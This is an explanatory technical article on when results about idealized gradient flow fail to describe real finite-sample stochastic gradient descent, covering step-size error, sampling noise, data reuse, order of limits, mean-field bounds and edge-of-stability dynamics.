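# When conclusions from infinite-data gradient flow fail to describe finite-sample stochastic training

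## The idealized training run and the real one

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that make its outputs good. The loss function ℓ(θ; z) scores a network with parameters θ on a single example z, such as an image with its label, and a small loss means that the output is close to the desired one. The *population loss*, L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], is the expected loss over the distribution that the data come from, as if data were unlimited. The *empirical loss*, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ), is the average loss over the n examples in the training set. A developer wants a low population loss but can compute only the empirical loss, and checks the result on test examples that were not used in training.

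The standard way to lower a loss is *gradient descent*. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the parameters a little the other way:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ)

The number η is the *step size*, or learning rate. As η shrinks toward zero and the number of steps grows in proportion, the jagged path approaches a smooth curve that satisfies dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where the training time t is the number of steps multiplied by η. This is *gradient flow*. Conversely, solving that equation numerically by Euler's method gives gradient descent. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, notes that machine learning reverses the usual priorities of numerical analysis: the steps don't have to stay close to the flow as long as they end at a low loss, and the flow serves as a model of the steps.

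The idealized training run is gradient flow on the population loss, with unlimited data, exact gradients, infinitely small steps and often unlimited training time. Much of the theory of how networks learn is about this run. Developers train real networks with some version of stochastic gradient descent, on finite data, with sizeable steps, for as long as the budget allows. The two runs often agree well enough, but they sometimes end at different solutions, and then a theorem about the idealized run is poor evidence about the real model.

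### Why theorists study the idealized run

Gradient flow has no randomness and no step size, so the starting point alone determines the whole path, and proofs don't have to account for either. *Convergence of Gradient Flow for Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (Diederen, Rauhut and Terstiege, 2026) studies linear convolutional networks, which are image-processing networks without their nonlinear parts. It proves that with squared loss and a mild condition on the data, gradient flow converges to a point where the gradient is zero, wherever it starts. The comparable results it cites for gradient descent, on a simpler kind of linear network, put an upper limit on the step size. The paper's flow runs on the empirical loss, so it idealizes the training steps without assuming infinite data.

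Sometimes the equation can even be solved analytically. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) surveys such cases. Saxe and colleagues (2014) solved the classic one, the deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. For suitable data and starting values, gradient flow splits into separate one-variable equations, whose solutions show that the network learns stronger correlations in the data before weaker ones. Later work found a similar progression from simple to complex in nonlinear networks. Under gradient flow, certain combinations of the weights also stay exactly constant. These conservation laws help in computing where the weights end up, but stochastic training breaks them slightly.

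Other results depend on η going to zero. Pedro Domingos, for example, proved a theorem that rewrites a trained network's output as a weighted comparison of the new input with the training examples. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) points out that the theorem does not directly extend to finite steps and random batches.

The practice reflects a broader belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to models of infinite size, much as a grid on a computer approximates a continuous fluid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and extend it, more tentatively, to step size, batch size and dataset size. If it holds, finiteness would typically reduce performance somewhat and save some money, with no other effect. They concede that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it, and they say it would be refuted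 by a general benefit from finite-size effects that no other method could deliver. The hypothesis is about performance, but two runs can reach the same loss and still produce different functions, which matters to anyone who wants to know how a model will behave.

### What real training puts in its place

Real training differs from the idealized run in four ways. It moves in finite steps rather than continuously, uses sampled gradients rather than exact ones, trains on a finite and usually reused dataset rather than the full distribution, and stops rather than running indefinitely.

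Gradient descent follows each gradient for some distance before evaluating a new one, although the gradient is accurate only at the point where it was evaluated. For a small learning rate η and a fixed amount of training time, the resulting error is proportional to η, under smoothness conditions that Perko sets out. With a large η, gradient descent can behave qualitatively differently from gradient flow. On a bowl-shaped loss ½dθ², gradient flow converges to the minimum whatever the curvature d. Gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηd at every step, so it diverges when ηd exceeds 2.

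Computing the exact gradient of the empirical loss requires a pass through the whole dataset for each update. *Minibatch SGD* (stochastic gradient descent) instead uses the average gradient over a small random batch. Popular batch sizes include 32 and 64, according to lecture notes from MIT. The batch gradient equals the exact gradient on average, but nearly every individual batch gives some error. If the examples are drawn independently, the variance of this error is inversely proportional to the batch size.

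In *one-pass* (or online) SGD, every update uses examples that training has not used before, so it follows an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. One-pass SGD therefore works directly on the population loss, even with finitely many examples. *Multi-pass* SGD lowers the empirical loss by going through the same n examples repeatedly, in passes called epochs. Perko calls one-pass training impractical, since data are limited and using each example once seems wasteful. That fits a good deal of training but is too strong for language-model pretraining, where much of the text gets few repeats or none.

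Reusing examples matters most when labels contain mistakes. Under *fresh label noise*, an example's label gets a new random error each time the example is used. Under *fixed label noise*, the mistakes are part of the dataset. The two are indistinguishable during the first pass, but fixed mistakes repeat in every later epoch, so a large enough network can memorize them.

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) tested how much reusing data changes the test performance of image classifiers. They generated six million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and trained each network twice with the same code. In what they call the Real World, the network trained on 50,000 images for 100 epochs, and in the Ideal World it trained on 5 million images in one pass. Test performance was similar in both, often within 3% for 500 randomly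 chosen convolutional networks. However, another network had supplied the labels, so the reused dataset contained little random label error to learn. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, report that theorists have since found significant differences between one-pass and multi-pass training in models with high-dimensional data.

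Nakkiran and colleagues claim agreement between the Real World and Ideal World networks only until the Real World network's training error falls to about 1%. After that, the Real World network has almost nothing left to learn from its 50,000 images and essentially stops changing, while the Ideal World network keeps improving. The finding therefore depends on when training stops, whereas theorems often describe where training goes as time runs to infinity. A real run ends at a particular step, perhaps long before it has settled.

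### An example with one solution

Suppose the data are numbers x with mean μ and variance σ², and the model is a single parameter θ that estimates the mean, with loss ½(θ − x)². Every version of training can then be solved exactly.

The population loss is ½(θ − μ)² + σ²/2 and its gradient is θ − μ, so gradient flow gives θ(t) = μ + (θ₀ − μ)e⁻ᵗ, which converges to μ with no random error. The gradient of the empirical loss is θ minus the sample mean, so gradient flow on that loss converges to the sample mean, which differs from μ by a random amount with variance σ²/n. Training longer does not remove this difference.

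One-pass SGD with a batch of one and a constant step follows the rule

θₖ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₖ + ηxₖ₊₁

Each step shrinks the old deviation from μ by the factor 1 − η and adds new noise of variance η²σ². The variance v settles where these two effects balance, at v = (1 − η)²v + η²σ², so v = ησ²/(2 − η). Statisticians call this update rule the exponentially weighted moving average. Roberts introduced it in 1959 for monitoring processes, and Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derives the same variance by summing the weights.

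The table below gives the results for σ = 1, n = 100 and η = 0.1. The last row applies when each update draws one of the 100 examples at random.

| Training run | Where it ends up | Variance around μ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population gradient flow | at μ | 0 | 0 |
| Empirical gradient flow | at the sample mean | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| One-pass SGD, constant step | hovering around μ | about 0.053 | 0.23 |
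| Multi-pass SGD, constant step | hovering around the sample mean | about 0.062 | 0.25 |

One-pass SGD draws fresh examples instead of resampling a finite dataset, but it still does worse than the sample mean because its step size is constant. With a step of 1/k at the k-th update, it would compute a running average, and one pass through 100 examples would end exactly at their sample mean. In *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the constant-step calculation to a general curvature to explain what they call a noise floor. Each step shrinks the old error but adds new noise, so longer training alone cannot bring the parameters to rest. They report that many large image-generating diffusion models still train with constant steps and average recent parameters to damp the fluctuations. They also prove that when the loss is not quadratic, this average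 can settle away from the minimum.

Finite steps and early stopping also affect where training ends. A run that starts one unit from μ and takes ten exact-gradient steps of size 0.1 ends 0.349 units from μ. Gradient flow from the same start ends 0.368 units away after the same training time.

Even so, each run in the table typically ends within about a quarter of a unit of μ. The loss has one minimum, and every update pulls θ back toward it or toward the nearby sample mean, so earlier errors fade.

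### When many solutions fit, or errors grow

That safety disappears if we replace θ with a product of two parameters, a·b, and keep the same data and loss. Every pair with ab = μ is then a perfect solution, so the minima form a curve.

Gradient flow keeps the imbalance a² − b² exactly constant, which is one of the conservation laws mentioned above. With μ = 1 and a start at a = 3, b = 0, gradient flow must end at about a = 3.02, b = 0.33. One step of SGD multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²g², where g = ab − x is the error on the sampled example. If gradients are exact, the error goes to zero as training converges, and most of the initial imbalance can remain. In one-pass SGD the error never settles to zero, because each new x differs from μ. At η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the imbalance then shrinks by roughly 1% or more per step on average, and within several hundred steps a and b are about equal in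 size, each fluctuating around 1.

Both runs predict a value near μ, but they end at different parameters. In a larger network, solutions that agree on the training data can differ on other inputs. A training algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss is called *implicit bias*. It can affect the result most under *interpolation*, when a network fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, because a large network can usually do that in infinitely many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected network that can represent every function the convolutional one can. Both came close to zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new ones. The fully connected network could have represented the better solution, but training did not reach it.

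Errors can also grow near the top of a ridge in the loss, where gradient flow itself pushes nearby paths apart. A deviation of size ε becomes εeᶜᵗ after time t, for some rate c. With c = 1, a deviation of 0.001 reaches 1 by t = 7. Two almost identical runs can then descend into different valleys, and a small step size delays this only briefly.

### The order of limits

The idealized run takes the amount of data and the training time to infinity, and the step size to zero. The result can depend on which of these limits is taken first, an issue theorists call the *order of limits*.

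Estimating the mean already shows it. After k steps of one-pass SGD, the expected squared error is

(1 − η)²ᵏ(θ₀ − μ)² + [ησ²/(2 − η)]·[1 − (1 − η)²ᵏ]

If k goes to infinity first, the error stops depending on the starting point but keeps its noise floor, which then goes to zero as η shrinks. If η goes to zero first with k fixed, the parameter never moves, and the error stays at (θ₀ − μ)² for every k. The gradient flow limit removes this dependence on order by holding the training time kη fixed while η shrinks. A real run has one η and one k, and which limit describes it better is an empirical question.

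The order in which data and training time go to infinity can matter in the same way. Suppose that a random 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong. If data become unlimited first, a flexible classifier learns the more probable label for each input, which is the correct one. If training on a finite dataset runs to completion first, the network fits the wrong labels too, and a larger dataset need not help, because the network will also fit all of its labels. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the resulting classifier to act roughly as if it drew its answers at random in the proportions of the labels, so it would be wrong about 10% of the time however large the dataset.

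*Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a very small network, that SGD can fail to follow gradient flow if training time grows as the step size η shrinks. The network has two ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. A first task turns the units toward the same direction, and a second requires them to separate. Under gradient flow, they separate after a delay proportional to T, the time spent on the first task. The delay is about 0.085T at the settings used in the simulations. For any fixed T, one-pass SGD also separates them if η is small enough. But if T grows even slightly faster than log(1/η) as η shrinks, then with high probability SGD fails to separate the units for a time exponential in 1/η.

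Only inputs that activate one unit and not the other drive the units apart. When the angle between the units is δ, these inputs make up a fraction δ/π of the total, and the first task shrinks δ exponentially. The population gradient always includes them, but a batch of 16 almost never does, and until one appears, the other inputs draw the units closer together. The proof covers a set of starting points that random initialization lands in only about 1% of the time, so it establishes that the mismatch can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is. It does not contradict the theorems that tie SGD to gradient flow, such as the one in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026), because those theorems fix the training time first and then determine how small the steps must be.

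Classical results show that SGD follows gradient flow as the step size goes to zero, with the number of examples and the dimension of the data held fixed. Fan and Wang instead let the number of examples and the dimension grow together, keep the step size proportional to the batch size, and find that the path of SGD differs from gradient flow even in the limit. In their simulations, SGD can end at a different minimum with different test performance. The two paths agree only when the step size, in their units, becomes small compared with the batch size.

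## When results about the idealized run carry over

Many theorems relate real training to the idealized run. Some bound the distance between the paths the two runs take. Others show only that both runs reach a low loss, which is easier to prove but gives less information about the trained model.

### How fast the two paths can separate

Suppose gradient descent and gradient flow start at the same point on the same loss f and both run for training time T. The gradient of f changes by at most a constant L per unit of distance. A second constant, M, bounds the second time derivative of the flow's path, which measures how sharply the path bends or changes speed.

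During one step, gradient descent moves in a straight line at constant speed while the flow adjusts continuously. By Taylor's theorem this adds at most η²M/2 to the gap between them. The gap Δₖ that already exists can also grow, because the two runs now use gradients from different points, and these differ by at most LΔₖ. Together this gives

Δₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηL)Δₖ + η²M/2

The gap starts at zero, so summing the geometric series over k = T/η steps yields

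Δₖ ≤ (ηM/2L)[(1 + ηL)ᵏ − 1] ≤ ηM(eᴸᵀ − 1)/(2L)

For any fixed T the bound is proportional to η, but it grows exponentially with LT. With M = L = 1 and η = 0.001, the bound is 0.074 at LT = 5, which is useful, and about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ at LT = 50. Reducing the latter to 0.1 would take a step size of about 4 × 10⁻²³ and more than 10²⁴ steps. Even short runs can reach LT = 50. LT equals ηL times the number of steps, so at ηL = 0.1 a run gets there in 500 steps.

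The bound is this loose because it assumes the loss curves downward at the maximum rate everywhere, like the ridge described earlier. Most losses don't, so the true gap is smaller. For example, the bowl ½θ², started at θ = 1, also has M = L = 1, but with η = 0.001 the true gap never exceeds 0.0002, however long the runs last.

### Curvature along the path

Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, get a better bound by using only the curvature near the path that the flow takes. At each point, let m be minus the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so that m is positive wherever the loss bends downward in some direction and larger where it bends more sharply. A theorem from numerical analysis lets them replace LT in the exponent with the integral of m along the path. For a constant positive m, the error still grows like (eᵐᵀ − 1)/m. For a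 convex loss, m is at most zero, and the error grows no faster than T. For a strongly convex loss, which bends upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the error stays below a fixed multiple of η for all T.

They also construct a non-convex loss on which gradient descent leaves the flow unless its step size is exponentially small. So no theorem about losses in general can remove this exponential requirement, and any improvement has to rely on properties specific to neural networks.

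At first sight networks look like a bad case. In a linear network with three or more layers, m can be arbitrarily large: multiply one layer by 1,000 and divide another by 1,000, and the output is unchanged but the curvature becomes extreme. Gradient flow from a small starting point never visits such places, because its conservation laws keep the layers balanced. Elkabetz and Cohen prove that along its path, for a network with n layers and one output, m is at most about

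(n − 1) · ‖∇φ(W)‖ · ‖W‖^(1−2/n)

where W is the product of all the layers and φ is the loss as a function of W. Early in training W is small, and near a global minimum ∇φ is small, so the path bends downward only moderately in between. They extend the analysis to networks with ReLU units and to convolutional networks.

From this they derive a guarantee that gradient descent on a deep linear network with one output reaches a global minimum from almost every random starting point of a suitable kind. However, for three layers, a favorable start and a target loss within 0.01 of the minimum, their formula permits a step size of only about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Both the step size and the number of steps depend exponentially on depth.

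Elkabetz and Cohen's experiments are more encouraging than their theorem. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using exact gradients of the empirical loss, and compared a step size of 0.001 with step sizes 2 to 20 times smaller. After equal training time, the distance between the runs was small compared with the distance each had traveled. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 was therefore probably already close to gradient flow on these networks. This is weak evidence about larger steps, which can run into the stability threshold of 2/η, and no evidence about sampling noise, because the gradients were exact.

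### From a convergent flow to SGD that learns

SGD doesn't have to stay near the gradient flow path to reach a low loss. *From Gradient Flow on Population Loss to Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Sekhari, Kale and colleagues, 2022) proves that if gradient flow on the population loss converges to a global minimum at a known rate, then under some further conditions one-pass SGD also reaches a low population loss, even if it takes a very different path.

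Their tool is a *Lyapunov potential*, a nonnegative function Φ(θ) that decreases along every path of the flow. Let F(θ) be the population loss minus its minimum value. Sekhari and colleagues require that

⟨∇Φ(θ), ∇F(θ)⟩ ≥ F(θ)

so the flow lowers Φ at a rate of at least F. Since Φ cannot fall below zero, the integral of F over the whole run is at most Φ(θ₀). The flow never raises F either, so F after time t is at most Φ(θ₀)/t. For a convex loss, half the squared distance to the minimum is such a potential.

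For a non-convex loss it is often unclear where to look for one. The converse theorem builds it from the convergence rate. Suppose that R(θ, t) bounds the excess loss that remains after the flow has run for time t from θ. Then define

Φ(θ) = ∫₀^∞ R(θ, t) dt

which is a bound on all the excess loss still to come. As the flow moves forward, it uses up this total at a rate of at least F. If R = F(θ)e⁻ᵗ, for example, the integral is F itself. The rate has to shrink to zero and be consistent along each path, in the sense that starting further along cannot make the bound worse. If it shrinks so slowly that the integral is infinite, as with 1/t, Sekhari and colleagues integrate an increasing function of R instead, and the final guarantee is then about that function of the loss.

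The potential makes SGD easy to analyze. On average, one step lowers Φ by at least ηF, apart from an error of at most η²K that comes from the finite step and the noise. Adding up n steps gives

average excess loss ≤ Φ(θ₀)/(ηn) + ηK

and the best choice of η turns the right-hand side into 2√(KΦ(θ₀)/n). Every step uses one new example, so n counts examples as well as steps. With K = Φ(θ₀) = 1, an excess loss of 0.1 takes 400 examples and an excess loss of 0.01 takes 40,000. In general the number grows like 1/ε² for a target ε, up to logarithmic factors. The full theorem holds with probability at least 0.7, for a point picked at random from the SGD path.

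Three assumptions keep the error term under control:

- The squared gradient of F is at most some increasing function of F.
- The second derivatives of Φ are at most some increasing function of Φ.
- Large errors in the sampled gradient are exponentially rare, although their typical size may depend on the loss.

These assumptions matter because convergence of the flow alone guarantees nothing about training with finite steps. For any number of steps, Sekhari and colleagues construct a convex loss with a single minimum on which gradient flow converges at the usual 1/t rate, but gradient descent fails to come within 0.1 of the minimum loss in that many steps at any step size. It is also not known which flow rates produce a potential that meets the second assumption, so the assumption has to be checked for each new problem.

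Phase retrieval is one problem that passes this test. The task is to recover a hidden vector w* from the squares of its inner products with random vectors, and the population loss F is non-convex. The flow's rate includes a delay of up to 1/⟨w₀, w*⟩², where w₀ is the starting point. Integrating that rate gives the potential Φ(w) = F(w)(1 + 1/⟨w, w*⟩²), which is infinite at the start if w₀ is perpendicular to w*. A random unit vector in d dimensions has a squared overlap of about 1/d with w*, so Φ is roughly d times F at a random start. A guarantee stated as 1/√n can therefore omit a large factor that depends on the dimension.

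The theorem covers only fresh examples. Its proof requires the sampled gradient to equal the population gradient on average, given the current parameters. Once training reuses an example, the parameters depend on that example, and the two gradients no longer match on average. A developer who resamples a fixed dataset at random could apply the same argument to the empirical loss, but the guarantee would then be about training error. Whether the data are fresh or reused, a low loss does not determine which solution SGD has found, as the earlier example with a and b showed.

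### Very wide two-layer networks

Some results for two-layer networks concern the learned function itself. If a network averages the outputs of N neurons and N is very large, we can describe the neurons by a probability distribution over their weights instead of tracking each one. Training then moves this distribution along its own gradient flow. Theorists call this the *mean-field limit*. In this limit, the width is infinite, the steps are infinitely small and the data is unlimited.

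Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, bound how far one-pass SGD on a finite network strays from this limit. If training adjusts only the first layer, then up to time T the two population losses differ, with high probability, by at most roughly

Ke^(KT) · [√(log N / N) + √(η(D + log N))]

Here D is the number of parameters per neuron, and K depends on how smooth and bounded the network and data are. Earlier bounds required many more than D neurons. In this one, the width needed does not depend on the dimension, but the step size must still be much smaller than 1/D. Because each step uses fresh data, a run of length T takes many more than TD examples.

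The result weakens quickly as training time T grows. If we ignore the logarithm and the factor K in front, an error of 0.1 requires about 2 million neurons at KT = 5 and about 50 billion at KT = 10. If training also adjusts the output weights, the exponent increases from KT to KT³.

Some problems need far longer runs. Suppose the label depends on the input only through one unknown direction. A new neuron barely overlaps with that direction, and depending on the function, gradient flow can take time of order d^(k/2) to find it. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, analyze cases where k is at least 4. With d = 100 and k = 4, the time is on the order of 10,000, and a bound that grows exponentially with time is useless. They prove that the distance between the finite network and the mean-field limit is instead at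 most a polynomial in d and t, divided by the smaller of √N and √n. While a neuron remains near its starting point, it hardly moves and errors hardly grow, so the long wait adds little error.

Their finite network follows gradient flow on the empirical loss of n examples, so the theorem allows training to reuse data if the dataset is large enough. But it requires that a small set of "teacher" neurons generate the labels, that the loss be strongly convex near each of them, and that the trained neurons react little, on average, to a disturbance in any one of them. The authors do not think all of their conditions are necessary.

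A newer bound holds for all time. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, replace the training time in the exponent with

S = ∫₀^∞ √(excess loss at time t) dt

measured along the mean-field flow. If the excess loss falls like (1 + t)⁻⁴, then S = 1 and the exponential factor stops growing. If it falls like (1 + t)⁻², the integral up to time t is log(1 + t), which has no limit. The square root has a simple origin: with squared loss, the downward curvature that a neuron encounters is at most proportional to the typical size of the network's remaining error. This is much the same mechanism that Elkabetz and Cohen found in deep linear networks, where downward curvature also fades as the fit improves.

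The same argument covers a finite training set and finite steps. If the mean-field loss falls faster than t⁻², and the early part of training does not make S too large, the numbers of neurons, examples and gradient descent steps needed to reach loss ε are all polynomial in d/ε. Glasgow and Bruna fix the width and let training continue, whereas earlier work with a similar condition took the limit of infinite width before the limit of infinite time. Applying the result still requires showing, for each problem, that the loss falls fast enough. In their simulations, it often does when the target is smooth.

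### Logistic regression and linear networks

Two results from 2026 treat standard models directly, and neither comes close to a general guarantee.

*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* studies a classifier with K classes, some much more common than others. Under population gradient flow, the classifier learns class i at a time proportional to (log K)/πᵢ, where πᵢ is the frequency of the class, so it learns common classes first. One-pass SGD follows the same schedule if the step size is small enough. The loss is convex, so the error from finite steps does not grow exponentially. Noise limits the step size more tightly. The step size has to shrink in proportion to 1/(1 + σ²d), where σ is the spread of the inputs within a class, and it has to be smaller still for longer runs or lower target losses.

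Even the analysis of the flow covers only times up to order 1/σ. Suppose there are 2,048 classes, the i-th most common class has frequency proportional to 1/i², and σ = 0.01. Ignoring constants, the guarantee then lasts only long enough for about the three most common classes to be learned. In simulations, training agrees with the noiseless formula early on, then keeps progressing but more slowly than the formula predicts. The theory does not yet explain this later phase. The paper leaves open the case of repeated passes over the data.

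Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, allow repeated passes over a finite dataset. They train a deep linear network with minibatch SGD, using shrinking step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. With probability one, the loss converges and the parameters approach the set of points where the gradient is zero. The proof compares SGD with a gradient flow restarted from SGD's current parameters. Over any fixed length of training time, the gap between the two shrinks as training goes on. This comparison does not show that SGD stays close to the flow from the original starting point, so it cannot identify which solution SGD approaches. The theorem also does not rule out SGD approaching a saddle point.

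It also needs an unusual penalty on large weights. In a deep linear network the gradient grows quickly with the weights, so an unlucky batch could increase the weights and make the next update even larger. To rule this out, Nguegnang and colleagues add a penalty that, for three layers, grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the overall size of the weights, whereas ordinary weight decay grows as the square. Their simulations stayed bounded with a weaker penalty and more slowly shrinking steps, which suggests that the conditions are stricter than necessary. Without any penalty, the question remains open for SGD, although Diederen and colleagues have settled it for gradient flow on linear convolutional networks.

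SGD with a constant step size η can converge if the gradient noise vanishes at the minimum. *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent* (Lugosi and Nualart, 2024) models SGD as a continuous random process and assumes that some parameters give zero loss on every possible example, so the noise vanishes there. Random label errors violate this assumption. For deep linear networks with a carefully chosen initialization, the paper shows that the process converges to a global minimum with probability as close to one as desired, if η is small enough.

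### Conditions that the theorems share

The details vary from theorem to theorem, but most of them depend on some version of these conditions:

- The step size is small compared with the curvature. With sampled gradients it often has to be small compared with 1/d as well, and smaller still for longer runs.
- The sampled gradient is correct on average for the loss in question. For the population loss this means fresh examples, unless the dataset is so large that the empirical gradient stays close to the population gradient throughout training.
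- Extreme gradient errors are rare. For the parameters to settle, the noise must also die out, either because the steps shrink or because the minimum has zero loss on every example.
- Something limits the growth of errors, such as convexity, a short run, or downward curvature that fades as the loss falls. Guarantees about the loss alone can use a well-behaved potential instead.
- The parameters stay in a region where the gradient does not change too abruptly, whether by assumption, by the choice of starting point, or because of a penalty on large weights.

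## How finite steps take training off the gradient-flow path

Ordinary training often breaks the condition that steps be small compared with the curvature. On a bowl-shaped loss ½sw² with curvature s, gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηs at every step. With η = 0.1 and s = 5, the factor is 0.5 and w shrinks steadily. With s = 15 it is −0.5, so w jumps across the minimum at each step but still converges. At s = 20 the factor is −1 and w bounces between two values forever. At s = 21 it is −1.1, and after 50 steps w is more than 100 times as large as at the start. Gradient descent is therefore stable only if s is below 2/η. Gradient flow has no such limit, because it multiplies w by e^(−st) over time t and so converges faster as s grows.

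With many parameters, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is the *sharpness*, S. If S exceeds 2/η, gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges along the sharpest direction, however flat the loss is in other directions.

### A correction that works for small steps

One way to improve gradient flow is to add a term for the step size. In one step, gradient descent moves the parameters by −η∇L. Gradient flow moves them by −η∇L + ½η²H∇L over the same training time, up to terms in η³, because the gradient changes along the way (H is the Hessian). Adding −½ηH∇L to the flow's velocity cancels the difference. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the corrected flow is ordinary gradient flow on the loss

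L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

To this order, finite steps act like a mild penalty on large gradients.

The table shows how much the correction helps on the quadratic loss. It gives the factor that multiplies w over one step, or over the same training time for the two flows.

| ηs | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Corrected flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
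| 1.5 | −0.500 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 2.1 | −1.100 | 0.122 | 0.014 |

At ηs = 0.1, the correction removes nearly all of the error. At 1.5 it increases the error, and at 2.1 it predicts almost immediate convergence where gradient descent diverges. The correction supplies the second term of the series log(1 − ηs) = −ηs − (ηs)²/2 − (ηs)³/3 − …, and *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) points out that such expansions converge only while ηs is below 1. Adding more terms would therefore not help at the two larger values.

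Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, tested the correction on neural networks. The correction improved slightly on gradient flow while the sharpness was below 2/η, but failed once the sharpness reached that value, where most of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow arises.

### The edge of stability

A small enough η would keep the sharpness below the threshold, but sharpness tends to rise during training. Researchers call this rise *progressive sharpening*, and nobody has fully explained it. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and others reported that under full-batch gradient descent the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, while the parameters oscillate without diverging. They named this regime the *edge of stability*. Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

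Cohen and colleagues describe a run that trained a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction by growing amounts, and the training loss rose. Then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings died down. This cycle repeated, and by about step 3,600 a second eigenvalue had also reached the threshold. The loss still fell over the whole run.

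Damian and others worked out in 2023 why the sharpness drops, and we can see the reason in the quadratic example by treating s as a second parameter. The gradient of ½sw² with respect to s is ½w², so every step lowers s by ½ηw², whatever the sign of w. If we start at s = 21 and w = 1 with η = 0.1, the swings in w grow for ten steps, to a size of about 1.8. By then s has fallen below 20, and the swings start to shrink. In this example s never rises again, but in a network progressive sharpening raises it.

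For a general loss, let θ̄ be the center of the swings, u the sharpest direction, and x the current displacement along it. Then

∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ̄)

The middle term produces the swings and changes sign with x. The last term has the same sign whether x is positive or negative, so a gradient descent step from either side also lowers the sharpness.

### The central flow

Predicting each swing is hard, especially when several eigenvalues are at the threshold and interact chaotically. Cohen and colleagues average over the swings instead. The average of x is zero, so the middle term disappears, but the average of x² is not. If θ now stands for the averaged position, and one step still takes training time η, the result for a single eigenvalue at the threshold is

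dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − ½σ²∇S(θ)

This is the *central flow*. Its first term is gradient flow, and its second pushes toward lower sharpness with a strength set by σ², the average squared size of the swings.

To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. By the chain rule, S changes at the rate −⟨∇S, ∇L⟩ − ½σ²‖∇S‖². The first part is the change that gradient flow alone would cause. When S is at 2/η and that part is positive, only one value of σ² holds S still:

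σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

Stronger progressive sharpening therefore produces larger oscillations. When S is below the threshold, or gradient flow would lower S anyway, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

Substituting σ² into the equation removes the component of ∇L along ∇S. The parameters then move along the surface S = 2/η, reducing the loss as much as possible without crossing it. Gradient flow would instead cross the surface into sharper regions, so a theorem about its end point may describe a point where gradient descent cannot settle.

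The derivation is informal, although Damian and others had proved a similar result under stronger conditions. The main evidence is how closely the central flow matches experiments. In the vision transformer run, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow, while its distance from gradient flow kept growing. The formula for σ² also matched the measured size of the swings. The match is worse at large step sizes and with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, and it may fail for networks with ReLU units.

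Below the threshold, plain gradient flow tracks gradient descent closely, far more closely than Elkabetz and Cohen's bound suggests. Cohen and colleagues say that this close match also lacks a theoretical explanation.

### Edge Flow and the unified account

The central flow sets the size of the swings instantly, so it cannot show the sharpness overshooting when training first reaches the threshold. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, gives the swings an equation of their own:

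dθ/dt = −½[∇L(θ + xu) + ∇L(θ − xu)]

du/dt = 2[H − (uᵀHu)I]u

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The first equation moves the center by the average of the gradients at the two ends of a swing. The second turns u toward the sharpest direction. The third makes the swings grow when S is above 2/η and shrink when it is below. S settles near this threshold, although no equation fixes it there, because larger swings push the center toward lower curvature. When x = 0, the model is gradient flow.

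Edge Flow also takes less compute to simulate than the central flow, since each update requires only two gradients and one Hessian-vector product. Marion compared both with gradient descent on a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images with η = 0.02. Both tracked the loss and path of gradient descent, though they stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent. Only Edge Flow reproduced the overshoot and the damped oscillation that followed.

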